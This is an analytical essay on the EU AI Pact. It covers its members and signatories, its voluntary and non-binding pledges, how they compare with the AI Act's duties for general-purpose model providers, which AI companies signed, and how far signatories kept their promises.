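Moltzau has discussed his work on the Pact in at least one interview, a 46-minute podcast episode of 16 May 2025. The episode description in Radio and Podcast's *#121 Alex Moltzau* (2025) mentions the Pact as part of his career and lists the balance between regulation and innovation as a topic, but does not give his opinion of either. No written assessment of the Pact by him is known outside Medium.

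### Members and signatories

Any organisation can join the Pact's network, including universities, charities and public bodies. Members attend webinars and share their experience of preparing for the Act without having to make any commitments. Companies that provide or deploy AI systems can also sign pledges, which is a separate step. By 15 December 2025 the Pact had 3,265 members and more than 230 signatories, according to the European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025), so only about 7 percent had signed pledges. Moltzau's profile gives almost the same figures for when he left the AI Office, more than 3,200 members and more than 230 signatories, so he probably left around the end of 2025 or soon after.

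Every signatory makes three core pledges (AI Office, 2024). The company agrees to draw up a governance strategy that both encourages its own use of AI and prepares it to comply with the Act. It also agrees to map the systems it provides or uses in high-risk areas, and to promote AI literacy, meaning its staff's understanding of the technology.

The AI Pact also has 17 optional pledges, ten for developers of AI systems and seven for deployers. Developers can promise to identify foreseeable risks, adopt policies on dataset quality, build in logging and human oversight, and mark AI-generated content with watermarks or similar techniques. Deployers can promise to assess risks to fundamental rights, tell workers and their representatives about AI in the workplace, and give people a clear explanation when an AI system contributes to a decision that harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

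An employer that signed this last pledge and used the ranking software from the earlier example would owe a rejected applicant some explanation, at least morally. But the employer can only explain what it knows, and it may not know that the model gives lower scores to applicants with career gaps.

The wording of the pledges gives companies a lot of discretion. Signatories agree to make "best efforts", often only "to the extent feasible", and a company that cannot fulfil a pledge by itself can promise to contribute to it. The European Commission states that the pledges "are not legally binding". Signatories let the AI Office publish their pledges and agree to report on the results after twelve months, but the text provides for no audit or penalty.

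### Pledges for systems, duties for models

In a footnote, the AI Office told companies not to include requirements for general-purpose models in their pledges. It wrote that these requirements "will mostly be dealt with by the Codes of Practice". Even so, some pledges resemble the legal duties of model providers, which the European Commission's *Article 53* and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduce.

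| Legal duty of model providers | Closest pledge | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep technical documentation (all models) | Build logging into AI systems | Logs record how a system runs, not how the provider trained and tested the model |
| Inform companies that build on the model (all models) | Inform deployers about a system's proper use, limits and risks | The pledge helps users of a finished product, not the company building it |
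| Have a copyright policy (all models) | None | |
| Publish a summary of training content (all models) | Adopt policies for high-quality datasets | The pledge requires no disclosure |
| Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing (systemic risk) | None | |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks (systemic risk) | Identify and mitigate risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | The pledge concerns the use of particular systems |
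| Report serious incidents (systemic risk) | None | |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure (systemic risk) | None | |

The pledge to inform deployers comes closest to a duty on model makers. If the model's maker sold hiring software itself, it could sign this pledge and the ones on datasets and risks, which would give it a reason to look for the bias against career gaps. None of the pledges would cover its work if it only supplied the model to another company.

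There was a good case for the exclusion. The Code of Practice was going to cover the same duties in far more detail, and a second set of voluntary promises would have let companies choose the easier set. The model duties were also due to apply in August 2025, a year before most of the high-risk rules, so voluntary promises would have been needed for less time.

The AI Office collected questions from the Pact's webinars and from consultations and answered them in a document on general-purpose models, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The document covers the compute threshold, open-source models, and how responsibility shifts when another company fine-tunes a model. A model provider could therefore learn about its duties through the Pact's network without promising anything about them.

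### Which model companies signed

The Pact had 115 signatories at its launch, according to Agence Europe's *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories*. Kroet (2024) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon among first AI Pact signatories* that some 700 companies had previously shown interest. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and DIGITIMES also listed the model developers Aleph Alpha and Cohere. Meta, Apple, Mistral and Anthropic did not sign. Neither they nor Elon Musk's xAI appear on the Commission's later list of more than 230 companies.

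Signing the AI Pact did not necessarily commit a developer to much. In an update to *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024), OpenAI announced that it had signed the three core pledges and mentioned none of the optional ones. It had promised a governance strategy, a list of systems in high-risk areas and staff training, all of which it could provide without changing ChatGPT or the model behind it.

A company could also stay out of the Pact without opposing the Act. Meta told reporters that it was concentrating on complying with the Act and might join the Pact later. Meta later rejected the Code of Practice, but Mistral, which had also stayed out of the Pact, signed it. Signing the Code commits a model developer to much more than signing the Pact does, so Mistral's absence from the Pact shows little about whether it would accept rules for its models.

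Most signatories are not known for developing large models. The Commission's list includes Porsche, IKEA and Brittany Ferries. It also includes Workday and Beamery, which sell recruitment software, and the staffing company Adecco. The pledges on high-risk systems are more relevant to companies like these.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

The Commission published its results in December 2025 and wrote that all signatories had "initiated internal processes" to meet the core pledges. That is a low standard, since a company that has only begun to list its high-risk systems meets it. The AI Office had received only 105 reports, fewer than half the number of signatories, because companies that joined later did not have to report yet. The reports alone therefore cannot support a statement about all signatories, though most of the 115 companies that signed at the launch may well have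 reported, given how close the two numbers are.

The European Commission also wrote that more than half of the signatories had "gone beyond their commitments" with measures such as human oversight and the labelling of AI-generated content. But these measures were among the optional pledges, and the Commission had already announced on launch day, in *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024), that more than half of the signatories had chosen some of them. The later figure may therefore be a count of promises rather than results.

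The Commission saw the most progress on AI literacy. Companies ran awareness campaigns, trained staff and wrote guidelines for everyday use, and many adapted procedures they already had for the EU's data protection law. Larger companies shared tools and advice with start-ups. Signatories complained that technical standards and official guidance came too late, and that it was hard to see how the Act fits with other laws. All of this information comes from the companies themselves, and the Commission's overview gives no results for individual companies.

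*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on a different set of voluntary promises, the eight commitments that AI companies made to the White House starting in 2023. The scores were based on what the companies had publicly disclosed. The average was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 percent. On the security of model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

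Outsiders cannot check whether a company that scored zero keeps its promise to protect its weights, though it may protect them well and have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. The researchers recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify. The Pact's published totals do not allow such verification. The Pact also has no pledge on securing model weights, the area where the companies did worst on their White House commitments.

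### Promises ahead of a law

Morucci (2024) wrote in *More than 100 companies signed EU Pact for AI* that the absence of Meta, Apple and Mistral did "not bode well for the effectiveness of European standards". The Commission answered that taking part was voluntary and that the Pact helped companies plan work they would have to do anyway. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said he hoped more would sign, "but these are private companies and they are entitled to make their own decisions", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

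The Commission's answer is a good one where the law followed soon. AI literacy became a legal duty in February 2025, little more than four months after the launch, so companies that had already begun training their staff had a head start. The Digital Omnibus softened this duty in July 2026, but companies must still take measures to support their employees' AI literacy. The duty applies to Meta even though it refused to sign the Pact.

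The main difference from the joint paper of 2023 is that France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct in place of binding rules for foundation models, while the Commission used the Pact to prepare companies for a law that the EU had already adopted. The Pact by itself is weaker than the joint paper because it has neither compulsory model cards nor possible sanctions. It did not need them because the Act would supply the obligations and the fines.

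The pledges run until the relevant rules apply, but the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. A recruitment software company that signed in September 2024 therefore has 16 more months in which it can drop its pledge on human oversight without breaking those rules. According to the Commission, the signatories' reports contributed to the proposal for the Omnibus, including their comments on the cost of compliance. It is not clear how much these comments influenced the delay.
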